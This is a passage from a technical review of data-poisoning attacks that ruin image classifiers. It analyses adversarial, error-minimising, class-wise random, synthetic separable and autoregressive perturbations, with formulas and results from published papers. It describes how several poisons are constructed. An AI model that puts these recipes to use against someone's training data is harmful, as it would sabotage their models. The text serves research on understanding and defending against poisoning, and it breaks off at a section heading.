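Fowl and colleagues first checked that the victim network, a ResNet-18, had learned something. It labelled 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without their perturbations. This is almost exactly its score on clean test images, so the failure doesn't depend on whether the network has seen the photographs before. They describe clean training images as adversarial examples for a network trained on the perturbed ones.

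The victim's errors also follow the attack's label map, as the workshop version already showed. If the perturbations only spoiled the images, the errors should be scattered across the classes.

Fowl and colleagues then repeated the relabelling experiment on their own poisons. A ResNet-18, which had scored 6.25% with the original labels, scored 78.98% when each image had the label that the crafting model gave it (a hard label), and 75.69% when each image had the crafting model's full list of class probabilities (a soft label). With hard labels, all five victim architectures scored between 74% and 79%. Only the labels changed, so the images contain plenty of information that is useful for recognising clean photographs. Fowl and colleagues describe the recovery as almost complete, but a network trained on clean data scores 94.56%. A victim could not use relabelling as a defence, because it requires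 the crafting model, and training that model requires the clean images.

A possible objection is that the labels alone carry the information. The labels a network assigns to many images reflect its boundaries between classes, and a new network might learn those boundaries whatever the images contain. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) had shown that a network can learn to classify clean test images from a training set of unperturbed images that are all mislabelled. To test this explanation, Fowl and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 crafting model to label photographs of street numbers, then trained new networks on them. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-18 scored 30.19% and the best of the five architectures scored 40.71%.

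These scores are well above chance, so the labels carry some information, but they are far below the 74–79% that networks reached with the relabelled poisons, so the labels cannot account for all of that accuracy. The control is lenient, though, because street numbers have little in common with animals and vehicles. Unperturbed CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels, as in Wallace's experiment, would have made a harder comparison. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that the objection is a rival explanation. If a network labels a picture of a horse "frog" because of its green background, a new network trained on that label learns to link green with frogs, which is also learning features from mislabelled images.

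In a further experiment, Fowl and colleagues relabelled the class-targeted poisons and removed every image that showed a cat. The only images labelled "cat" were aeroplanes with cat features added. The network trained on these images still recognised clean images of cats.

The same experiment shows that the visible content matters too. The cat images had been pushed towards "frog" and given that label, so removing them left no training images labelled "frog". The frog images, which had been pushed towards "truck" and labelled "truck", were still in the set. The network then tended to classify clean frogs as trucks, because no image linked frog features to the label "frog" and the frogs it had trained on were labelled "truck". A victim therefore learns both the shapes and the added features, and its predictions on clean images depend on which of them has more influence.

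### Adversarial examples that contain no features

The second step of the argument is not true of every adversarial example. Nakkiran built some that fool one network without borrowing features from the target class. He trained ten other ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, on CIFAR-10 and attacked his target network $f$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f,x,y_{\text{targ}}\big)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathcal{L}(f_i,x,y)\big]$$

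The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong label. The second keeps the ten other networks predicting the correct one, which discourages any pattern that networks in general would classify as the target class. With a budget of 8/255, these examples fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But only 0.8% of them produced the target label in a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

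Nakkiran then gave the images their target labels and trained a new network on them, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. On clean images, the network scored 2.5% when he counted the true class as correct and 75.9% when he counted the next class as correct. It had learned the visible content and almost nothing from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues ran a similar test with an adversarially trained network instead of the ordinary one. Such a network is insensitive to non-robust features, so attacking it should add few of them to the images. Their results and Nakkiran's all come from next-class datasets, so renaming the labels turns each result into a prediction about a poison. The table shows how a victim would classify clean images if it trained on the same perturbed images with their original labels.

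| Adversarial examples used | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network | 16.2% | 43.7% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained network | 65.5% | 5.8% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD | 40.4% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran, examples built not to transfer | 75.9% | 2.5% |

The last row shows that fooling the crafting model is different from adding features of another class. Nakkiran's examples fooled the crafting model almost perfectly but would make a weak poison. His ordinary PGD examples would do moderate damage. He made them with only ten steps, which fits the finding that poisons improve with more steps.

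Fowl and colleagues tested the prediction in the second row. When they used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the crafting model, the ResNet-18 victim still reached 81.79% accuracy on clean images, and the other four architectures reached between 77.70% and 85.58%. Accuracy may also have stayed high because adversarially trained networks are hard to fool, so the crafting model itself probably never assigned many of the perturbed images to the wrong class. Nakkiran's examples are cleaner evidence because the attack on the crafting model succeeded.

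Nakkiran made the broader criticism that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous, since every data distribution has some by that standard. He also constructed a task with no naturally fragile patterns, in which adversarial examples came from overfitting. The task was to tell black images from white ones, with a little pixel noise and some wrong labels. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted the wrong labels changed its answer on nearly all test images after a change of 0.01.

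Engstrom and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They had meant to claim that useful non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, and left a more precise definition to future research. They also took Nakkiran's result as support, because examples that did not transfer to other networks were useless for training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful, given that researchers extract them from supervised models. This matters less for poisoning, since the crafting model and the victim are both supervised classifiers trained on the same task. The argument requires only features that two such networks share, and ordinary PGD finds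 them.

### Whether the images are simply unnatural

An older view holds that adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of natural images. If so, a network trained only on adversarial examples would fail on clean images, whatever features the perturbations contain. Fowl and colleagues doubted this explanation because training on images with random noise does the victim model little harm. That control is weak on its own, since an optimised perturbation might move an image much further from the natural distribution than random noise of the same size.

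This view does not explain the relabelling result as easily, because changing the labels raised accuracy by more than 70 points without making the images any more natural. Unnaturalness also does not predict which classes the victim will confuse. It may still account for part of the damage, since victims trained with the crafting model's labels were still about 16 points less accurate than a network trained on clean images. Some of those labels may also describe the images poorly, and no experiment has separated the two causes.

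### Noise that adds features of the correct class

If the wrong-class argument is right, adding features of the correct class should be harmless. The label would match both the shape and the added features, so the victim would learn nothing false. Tao and colleagues added such features by using the same kind of attack to lower the loss on the true label, so that the crafting model became more confident in the right answer. They call these perturbations "hypocritical".

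| Perturbation at 8/255 | A different one for each image | One shared by the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 9.40% |
| Towards the correct class | 61.35% | 13.58% |

A ResNet-18 trained on clean data scored 94.62% in the same experiment. Helpful noise that differed from image to image did much less damage than adversarial noise, but it still lowered the victim's score by 33 points. When all images of a class shared the same helpful perturbation, the victim did little better than chance.

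Tao and colleagues offer a partial explanation with a simple model. Images of the two classes follow normal distributions with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, where

$$\mu=(1,\eta,\dots,\eta)$$

The first entry is one strong, robust feature, and the other $d$ entries are weak, non-robust ones. An attacker who can move each entry by $2\eta$ has two options. Moving the weak features to $-\eta$ makes them point to the wrong class, while moving them to $3\eta$ makes them stronger evidence for the correct class. In both cases, the best classifier for the perturbed data weights each feature by its new mean $\hat\mu$. Its accuracy on clean data is

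$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu\cdot\mu}{\sigma\,\lVert\hat\mu\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, this formula gives:

| Number of weak features | Trained on clean data | Weak features reversed | Weak features strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.3% | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 89.7% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 5.1% | 99.1% |

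Strengthening the weak features does harm because the classifier relies on them more than their real strength justifies. Tao and colleagues proved that both attacks always lower accuracy and that reversing the features is always worse, which matches the order of their results for separate perturbations. But the real losses were much larger than the formula allows. With this budget, the formula gives a loss of at most about 3.5 points from strengthened features, for any choice of $d$, $\eta$ and $\sigma$, while the real network lost 33 points with separate perturbations and 81 with shared ones.

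Excessive reliance on true features is therefore too weak an effect to explain the damage, at least in this model. Wrong-class features cannot explain it either, because the attack adds none deliberately. The same problem arises with error-minimising noise, which also makes images easier to fit and left a ResNet-18 at 19.85% accuracy in the comparison by Fowl and colleagues. Shortcuts, which are easy patterns that predict the label in training but are missing from clean images, explain these cases better. They explain adversarial poisons less well, since *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* found those poisons about as hard to separate with a linear classifier as clean data.

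## What makes perturbations coordinated

Tao and colleagues found that helpful perturbations did far more damage when all images of a class shared the same perturbation. "Coordinated" could naturally describe this sharing, but researchers also use words like it for perturbations that an optimiser adjusts together. An attack can have either property without the other.

### Two questions and four cases

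Calling perturbations "coordinated" can mean that the attacker computed them together, so that a change to one image affects what the attacker does to the others. It can also mean that the perturbations share a pattern tied to the label, so that images labelled "cat" contain something that images with other labels lack. Only the shared pattern is a property of the finished dataset. The victim trains only on that dataset, so joint computation can do harm only through how it changes the images.

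| Case | Computed together? | Shared pattern tied to the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random noise | No | No |
| Separately computed against one fixed model | No | Often, because every perturbation depends on the same model |
| One perturbation per class | Not if it is random; yes within each class if the attacker fits it to many images | Yes, by construction |
| Jointly optimised | Yes | Possibly, depending on the objective and the result |

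With independent random noise, the attacker draws every pixel change separately for each image. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. The average of 5,000 such perturbations is about one-seventieth the size of a single one, so the noise adds almost nothing that the images of a class share.

Fowl and colleagues' attack computes each perturbation separately. The perturbations can still resemble one another because they all come from the same crafting model and, in the class-targeted version, every image of a class has the same target.

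*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual terms for using one perturbation per image or one per class. Sample-wise noise changes image $x_i$ to $x_i+\delta_i$, while class-wise noise changes it to $x_i+\delta_{y_i}$, where $y_i$ is its label. On CIFAR-10, class-wise noise requires the attacker to choose ten perturbations instead of 50,000, or 30,720 numbers instead of 154 million. The ten can be generated at random, so all the images in a class can share exactly the same perturbation without anyone having optimised it.

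In a jointly optimised attack, each perturbation affects the others through the weights of a model trained on the perturbed images. Huang and colleagues' method alternates between training a model briefly on these images and updating all the perturbations against that model. The procedure does not require images of the same class to end up with similar perturbations, although they may.

### Accuracy in the two-class model

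The model that Tao and colleagues used to study helpful perturbations also shows why a pattern tied to the label matters. As before, a sample with label $y$ has feature means $y\mu$, where $\mu=(1,\eta,\dots,\eta)$ covers one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. Let $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $d=30{,}000$. The attacker can move each weak feature by up to 0.02, twice its mean, and does not change the strong feature.

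The sign of a single weak feature gives the correct label only 50.4% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the strong feature. Together, the weak features contain more information about the label than the strong one, and a classifier trained on clean data uses them.

A linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. It is correct exactly when $y(w\cdot x)$ is positive. This quantity is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is also normal, with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. This gives the accuracy formula used earlier:

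$$\Pr\big[y(w\cdot x)>0\big]=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

The best weights for clean data are $w=\mu$. Then $w\cdot\mu=1+d\eta^2=4$ and $\lVert w\rVert=2$, which gives $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%.

Suppose the attacker moves every weak feature by 0.02 against the label. Each feature's mean changes from $0.01y$ to $-0.01y$, and a classifier trained on the result learns the weights $(1,-0.01,\dots,-0.01)$. On clean data, $w\cdot\mu$ is $1-3=-2$ and the length of $w$ is still 2, so accuracy falls to $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. If the attacker instead moves every weak feature by 0.02 towards the label, the learned weights are $(1,0.03,\dots,0.03)$ and accuracy is $\Phi(10/\sqrt{28})$, or 97.1%.

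An attacker could also move each weak feature of each sample up or down by 0.02, tossing a coin each time to choose the direction. These moves are as large as those in the reversal, but they average to zero within each class. The class means don't change, and the variance of each weak feature rises only from 1 to 1.0004. The best weights hardly change, so accuracy remains about 97.7%.

If the attacker tosses the coins only once per class and applies the result to every sample in that class, the noise changes the class means. The learned weights then contain a random component almost unrelated to $\mu$. This component leaves $w\cdot\mu$ near 4 but raises the squared length of $w$ from 4 to about 10, so accuracy is $\Phi(4/\sqrt{10})$, or about 89.7%.

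| Change to each weak feature | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|
| None | 97.7% |
| 0.02 against the label | 15.9% |
| 0.02 towards the label | 97.1% |
| 0.02 up or down, with new random signs for each sample | about 97.7% |
| 0.02 up or down, with one set of random signs for each class | about 89.7% |

The author calculated these accuracies, which are not results from Tao and colleagues, and added the two random cases to their model. All four attacks move every weak feature by the same amount, so the accuracies differ only because of how the moves relate to the label and to one another.

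The result for sample-wise noise also requires the sign of the noise to be independent across features. If a single coin toss decides whether all 30,000 weak features of a sample move up or all move down, their errors are large and correlated. Fisher's discriminant, a standard linear method that accounts for this correlation, relies on the weak features much less and scores about 88.9% on clean data. Noise unrelated to the label can therefore do some harm if it has a consistent structure across features.

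The ranking of the shifts against and towards the label holds in general. If $R(f)$ is the share of clean samples that a classifier $f$ gets wrong, Theorem 2 of Tao and colleagues states that, for any $\eta>0$,

$$R(f_{\text{clean}})<R(f_{\text{towards}})<R(f_{\text{against}})$$

where each $f$ is the best classifier for the data named in its subscript. With $s=d\eta^2$, the theorem follows from

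$$\sqrt{1+s}\;>\;\frac{1+3s}{\sqrt{1+9s}}\;>\;\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{1+s}}$$

Squaring the left-hand inequality and multiplying out reduces it to $4s>0$. Both attacks in the theorem give all samples of a class the same shift, so the theorem is about the direction of a shared pattern. It does not compare shared patterns with unshared ones, and it does not depend on how the attacker found the shift.

### Why separate attacks on a linear model agree

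In this two-class model, an attacker does not need any joint planning to shift every weak feature against the label. Suppose the attacker trains a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on clean data and then attacks each sample separately. The loss on one sample is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ (leaving out a constant term in the score), and its gradient with respect to the sample is

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}=-\frac{y\,w}{1+e^{\,y\,w\cdot x}}$$

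The sample $x$ appears only in the denominator. This is always positive, so it changes the gradient's length and not its direction. The fast gradient sign method therefore adds

$$\delta=-\epsilon\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$$

to every sample with label $y$, whatever the sample contains. Extra steps of PGD only continue in the same direction until they reach the edge of the budget.

In the example above, the clean classifier has a positive weight on every weak feature. The attack therefore subtracts 0.02 from every weak feature when the label is $+1$ and adds 0.02 when it is $-1$, which is the shift that lowers accuracy to 15.9%. If thousands of people each perturbed one sample using the same published model, without contacting one another, they would produce the same dataset as a single attacker who perturbed all of it.

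Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. They note that the one-step method finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget for this model. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern was the sign of the model's weights, which a person could not readily recognise as related to 3s or 7s.

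The agreement is less exact when there are more than two classes. A linear classifier then has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class and gives each class a probability $p_k$. For an attack towards target $t$, the loss is $-\log p_t$, and the gradient step moves the image in the direction

$$w_t-\sum_k p_k w_k$$

The probabilities depend on the image, so the direction does too. But if the model is confident that an image belongs to class $y$, the sum is close to $w_y$ and the direction is close to $w_t-w_y$. All images that are confidently assigned to the same class and have the same target therefore start moving in nearly the same direction.

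An untargeted attack sets no common target, so it may perturb two photographs of dogs differently if one looks slightly like a cat and the other slightly like a horse.

### What carries over to deep networks

The gradient of a deep network depends on the image in more complicated ways. Many networks divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tracked these regions along the straight line from an image to its gradient-sign adversarial example and found that the line crosses many of them. This contradicts the strict form of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, but the paper also points out that the explanation needs only a gradient that stays reasonably constant along the line.

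That experiment concerns the gradient near a single image. For a poison, the attacker needs perturbations of different images to have something in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) provide evidence on this in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, where they looked for a single perturbation that would change a trained network's prediction on most images.

Their algorithm builds up a single perturbation $v$ as it goes through a set of images. Whenever adding $v$ fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to $v$ and projects the result back into the budget. With 10,000 ImageNet training images and a maximum change of 10 on a 0 to 255 scale, the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new images, depending on the network.

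Such perturbations can exist only if the directions that fool a network are related across images. To measure how closely they are related, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer on each of many images, scaled each perturbation to length one and made them the columns of a matrix. The columns would all lie along one line for a linear classifier with two classes, giving a matrix of rank 1, and would spread out over the whole space if the directions were random. For the deep network, a small number of directions accounted for much of the variation, which put it between these extremes.

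They then took the 100 most important directions and drew a random perturbation from the space these span. They tried it on images that had played no part in the calculation:

| Single perturbation added to every image, all of the same length | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 10% |
| Random direction within the 100-dimensional space | nearly 38% |
| Optimised universal perturbation | 85% |

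So the linear result carries over to deep networks in a weaker form. Perturbations computed separately against one deep network tend to share a limited set of directions, but they are not identical. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that a perturbation computed for one image, or the sum of the perturbations for many images, fooled far fewer images than a single perturbation of the same length optimised over many images. Fitting one perturbation to many images at once therefore helps when it has to work on all of them. A poisoner can give each training image its own perturbation, so no single perturbation has to work on every image.

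The universal perturbations pushed most images towards a few "dominant" labels, whatever their original class. Sharing a pattern across classes is less useful for a poison, since a pattern that appears equally in every class does not help the victim tell the classes apart. A poisoner wants a pattern that is common within a class and different between classes, which a class-targeted label map encourages by giving each class its own target.

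Perturbations may also have the same effect without changing the same pixels. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images and ran their algorithm again, they got perturbations that looked similar but overlapped little pixel by pixel, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1 (the value for identical perturbations is 1). Because a network can recognise a texture or an edge in many positions, separately computed poisons could share features of the target class even if averaging their pixel values left only a faint pattern.

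### Random noise and class-wise noise in experiments

The two-class model predicts that independent random noise is nearly harmless. In the control by Fowl and colleagues, such noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by four points, to 90.52%. This loss is small but larger than predicted, possibly because a real network trains on a limited number of images and can partly memorise the noise in each one. The formula instead assumes a classifier fitted to the exact distribution.

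Class-wise noise, by contrast, kept a new ResNet-18 from learning much that was useful for clean images, especially after epoch 15 of 60. Huang and colleagues found this with both random and adversarial noise. For the random noise, they drew one perturbation for each CIFAR-10 class and added it to every training image of that class. They made the adversarial noise using the universal method, with an already trained ResNet-18 and a fifth of the training images. They explain that class-wise noise correlates explicitly with the label, so the network can lower its training loss by learning the noise instead of the content.

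Before that point, however, the network learned something from the photographs. A victim who stopped training around epoch 15 could avoid much of the damage from the random noise. Early stopping helped less against the adversarial noise, because accuracy on clean images never rose above 50%. Huang and colleagues therefore describe both kinds of noise as only partially effective.

Early stopping is harder in practice than it looks on a chart of clean test accuracy. The victim needs clean images to see when accuracy starts to fall, and images held back from a poisoned training set contain the same patterns as the rest. Tao and colleagues chose their stopping point using 1,000 images held back from the training set, and their victim still scored only 10.12% after training on images with class-wise random noise.

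Huang and colleagues also tested whether victims learn to associate the shared pattern with the label. They added one class's noise to clean test images from another class and checked whether the network switched its prediction to the noise's class. With class-wise adversarial noise in 20% of the training images, the network did so more than 75% of the time. Random class-wise noise had to be in at least 80% of the training images for a similar effect. Networks can therefore learn one pattern less readily than another even when it is perfectly tied to the label, at least when clean images are also available.

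Class-wise and sample-wise noise are the ends of a range. For their error-minimising noise, Huang and colleagues generated two class-wise sets and picked one at random for each image. The ResNet-18 scored 25.41%, compared with 16.42% when every image of a class had the same noise. They note that mixing in more sets would eventually turn class-wise noise into sample-wise noise.

The same method allows a comparison of shared and unshared noise when both are jointly optimised. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reached 19.93% accuracy with sample-wise (unshared) noise and 16.42% with class-wise (shared) noise. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the accuracies were 14.81% and 3.95%. On photographs of street numbers, both kinds of noise brought accuracy below 10%, and the sample-wise noise did slightly more damage. Sharing one perturbation across a class therefore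 usually strengthened the attack, even though Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of the training images to make the class-wise noise.

### One perturbation per image or one per class

Tao and colleagues compared attacks that differ on the two questions, all at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They included L2C, a jointly optimised attack that Feng and colleagues published in 2019. L2C trains a separate network to produce a perturbation for each image, taking the victim's training into account.

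| Perturbation | Computed together? | Same for the whole class? | ResNet-18 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.62% |
| Adversarial, one per image | No | No | 15.70% |
| Adversarial, one per class | Within each class | Yes | 9.40% |
| Random, one per class | No | Yes | 10.12% |
| L2C | Yes | No | 15.76% |

The random class-wise noise is the clearest evidence that the two meanings of "coordinated" are different. The attacker optimised nothing, yet the victim did no better than guessing. In the two-class model, this kind of noise lowers accuracy only to about 89.7%. That model assumes the classifier weights every feature properly, but Tao and colleagues observed that a real network seemed to rely exclusively on the small random patterns, even though the images still contained many natural features.

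In a separate test, the same kind of random-pattern attack failed against DenseNet-121, although it damaged other architectures. Tao and colleagues suggest that architectures may differ in how strongly they are biased toward simple patterns. The noise in that test was also weaker, with its length limited to 0.5, whereas uniform random noise with a budget of 8/255 has a length of about 1 on a CIFAR-10 image. A larger random pattern might therefore have worked on DenseNet-121 too.

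L2C and the separate adversarial perturbations did almost equal damage. Tao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the difference of 0.06 points isn't meaningful. But L2C took 7,411.9 minutes, or more than five days, while the separate attack took 38.5 minutes, including the time to train the crafting model. Generating the random class-wise noise took about six seconds. L2C is only one jointly optimised method, and a better one might be worth the extra time.

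Using one adversarial perturbation per class instead of one per image lowered accuracy by another six points, while the same change for helpful perturbations lowered it by 48 points. One explanation is that per-image adversarial perturbations already share much of their pattern, since they all add features of the same target class. Per-image helpful perturbations strengthen the evidence for the correct class already in each image, so they may have less in common beyond what clean images of that class share.

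Even the six-point gain may partly reflect a weak version of the separate attack. Tao and colleagues used 100 steps of gradient descent for each image. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps and reduced the same victim architecture's accuracy to 6.25% with untargeted poisons and 7.25% with class-targeted ones. Both figures are lower than the 9.40% for class-wise adversarial noise, although the two groups also differed in other settings. The images of a class therefore do not need identical perturbations to push a victim's accuracy below chance.

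## Easy patterns tied to the label

The perturbations in a class can differ from one another and still share something that a network can learn. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for this common element in several attacks in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They found that a linear classifier could work out the label of nearly every training image from its perturbation alone. They concluded that availability attacks work by creating shortcuts, which the victim model learns instead of the image content.

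A shortcut can be any pattern that predicts the label and is easy for the victim model to learn. Unlike a wrong-class feature, it doesn't need to mean anything in clean images.

### Linear separability

Give each perturbation $\delta_i$ the label $y_i$ of its image. The perturbations are linearly separable if each class $k$ can have a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ such that

$$w_{y_i}\cdot\delta_i+b_{y_i}>w_k\cdot\delta_i+b_k\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } k\neq y_i$$

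A linear classifier can label every perturbation correctly. If there were two classes and each perturbation had two pixel values, a straight line would separate the classes.

To test for this, Yu and colleagues took perturbations for CIFAR-10, scaled each to length one, and trained two simple models to predict the labels from them. The attacks included L2C and NTGA, which uses a mathematical approximation of very wide networks in place of the victim model. The table shows accuracy on the training data.

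| Input | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, for comparison | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| L2C perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NTGA perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimising perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Untargeted adversarial perturbations | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Class-targeted adversarial perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The perturbations must share patterns within each class, including the class-targeted ones, which the attacker computes one at a time. A linear classifier could not reach these scores by memorisation. With 3,072 weights, it can usually separate randomly labelled points into two classes only if there are fewer than about 6,144 of them, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images. The untargeted perturbations have no common target within a class, which may be why they scored slightly lower.

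The crafting networks used ReLU, which makes a network piecewise linear, and that linearity could have caused the separability. Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smooth tanh function and got almost the same results.

### Noise built to be separable

These results do not show that separability causes the damage. To test that, Yu and colleagues made noise that was separable but had no connection to the images or to any trained network. For CIFAR-10, the procedure has three steps:

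1. Assign each class a different corner of a 25-dimensional cube. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class.
2. Arrange the 25 coordinates in a five-by-five grid and repeat each one to fill a block of 8 × 8 pixels.
3. Crop the result to 32 × 32 pixels, scale it down and add it to the image.

They limited the overall length of each perturbation to $\sqrt{3072}\times 6/255$, about 1.30, which corresponds to a typical change of 6/255 per pixel value. Changing every value by the full 8/255 would give a length of about 1.74.

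A ResNet-18 trained on images with this synthetic noise scored 13.54% on clean test images. In the same comparison, it scored 19.93% with error-minimising noise, 28.77% with L2C and 33.29% with NTGA. Only adversarial poisoning lowered accuracy further, to 6.25%. Other victim architectures scored between 10.6% and 28.3% with the synthetic noise. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.7% to 11.0%.

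Generating the synthetic noise for CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds on one processor core. Error-minimising noise took about 3,500 seconds on a GPU, and adversarial perturbations took about 4,100. For the ImageNet classes, both took more than 28,000 seconds, while the synthetic noise still took less than three.

Meaningless noise can therefore make a strong poison. But a victim that does not use the content of the images should still classify about 10% of them correctly. Adversarial poisons can push accuracy well below that, and a shortcut alone does not explain such systematic errors.

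### Separable noise that does little harm

One of Yu and colleagues' experiments contradicts their claim that linear separability is sufficient for a successful attack. When they skipped the second step and drew a separate coordinate for every pixel value, the noise should still have been separable, yet the victim's accuracy stayed high. This is probably because of data augmentation, since a random crop that shifts the noise by a few pixels changes a pattern of unrelated pixels much more than it changes a large block.

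The victim's architecture matters too. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, added the same random noise, with a length of 1, to every image of a class. Such noise is always separable if no two classes share a pattern. It reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 to 18.45% and of a DenseNet to 9.96%, but a VGG-19 still reached 81.98% and an EfficientNet 86.89%. With half the noise, the ResNet-18 reached 93.76%. The DenseNet result also suggests that Tao and colleagues' class-wise noise failed against that architecture because it was too weak.

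Replacing the unrelated pixels with 16 uniform blocks of colour gave a much more reliable poison, with accuracies between 12.97% and 25.49% on all seven architectures tested. So besides being separable, the pattern must survive augmentation and be easy for the particular network to learn.

### Harmful noise that is not separable

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also devised a poison that a linear classifier cannot separate. They generate its perturbations with an autoregressive process, in which each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones:

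$$\delta_t=\beta_1\delta_{t-1}+\beta_2\delta_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8\delta_{t-8}$$

The nine values in the equation fill a 3 × 3 window of pixels. For each image, the program fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slides the window across the image and computes one new value at each position. Finally, it discards the random border and scales the result to a length of 1. Each class has its own coefficients $\beta$, with a separate set for each colour channel. Two images of the same class therefore get different perturbations that follow the same rule.

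A convolutional network can detect the rule easily, because such networks work by sliding small filters across an image. A filter made of the eight coefficients and $-1$ computes

$$\beta_1\delta_{t-1}+\dots+\beta_8\delta_{t-8}-\delta_t=0$$

at every position if the perturbation belongs to the matching class. Using these filters, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, without any training, so that it classified the perturbations perfectly.

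A linear classifier relies on fixed patterns at fixed positions, and these perturbations have none. Reversing the signs of the random starting values reverses the signs of the whole perturbation, and both versions are equally likely. Each class's perturbations therefore average to zero, and if one version raises a linear classifier's score for the class, the other lowers it.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, confirmed this by repeating the linear test. The classifier labelled only 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations correctly, compared with 53.88% of clean images. Yet the 2022 paper reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with these perturbations scored only 11.75%. Later measurements were higher, at 13.77% in the 2023 paper and 17.41% in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. The same ten sets of coefficients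 also worked on two other datasets. An effective poison therefore does not need linearly separable perturbations.

In the 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that simplicity in a broader sense may matter more. This is harder to test, because what counts as simple depends on the network. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* found that autoregressive noise did not lower the accuracy of a two-layer network without convolutions, which scored 56.75% on clean images after training with the noise and 56.15% after training on clean data.

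### Perturbations on top of images

The victim never sees a perturbation by itself. In the 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore also ran the linear test on whole perturbed images, and in a further experiment they tried to remove the linear pattern. They trained a linear classifier on the poisoned images, found the ten-dimensional space spanned by its weight vectors, and subtracted each image's component in that space:

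$$x_{\text{new}}=(I-QQ^{\top})\,x$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The researchers then trained a new ResNet-18 on the altered images.

| Training data | Linear test, perturbations alone | Linear test, whole images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 53.94% | 94.37% | 90.16% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 100% | 100% | 25.75% | 87.99% |
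| Error-minimising, one per image | 100% | 100% | 24.56% | 65.17% |
| NTGA | 100% | 31.48% | 40.78% | 82.21% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 100% | 62.40% | 7.96% | 14.74% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 53.97% | 13.77% | 13.03% |

Adversarial perturbations are perfectly separable on their own, but a linear classifier has trouble finding them on top of real images. This probably explains why papers disagree. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* describes adversarial poisons as poorly separable, which matches the figure for whole images, but two groups measured 100% separability for class-targeted perturbations alone.

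Removing the linear pattern eliminated almost all of the synthetic poison's effect but barely changed the adversarial poison's. This suggests that adversarial poisons do not depend on a linear shortcut, but the test may have removed the wrong directions. The linear classifier was trained on whole images, and for adversarial poisons its weights resembled those learned from clean data. An experimenter with access to the clean images could instead fit the classifier to the perturbations alone and remove the directions it learns from them.

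Results for simpler victims also suggest that adversarial poisons don't contain an easy linear shortcut. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, a two-layer network without convolutions reached 55.78% accuracy when trained on adversarial poisons, almost the same as with clean data. Error-minimising noise reduced the same network's accuracy to 32.50%. A two-layer network can learn a linear rule, so an easily found linear shortcut in the adversarial poisons should have lowered its accuracy. The adversarial poisons did reduce the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, from 80.68% to 31.38%.

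### Perturbation-induced linearisation

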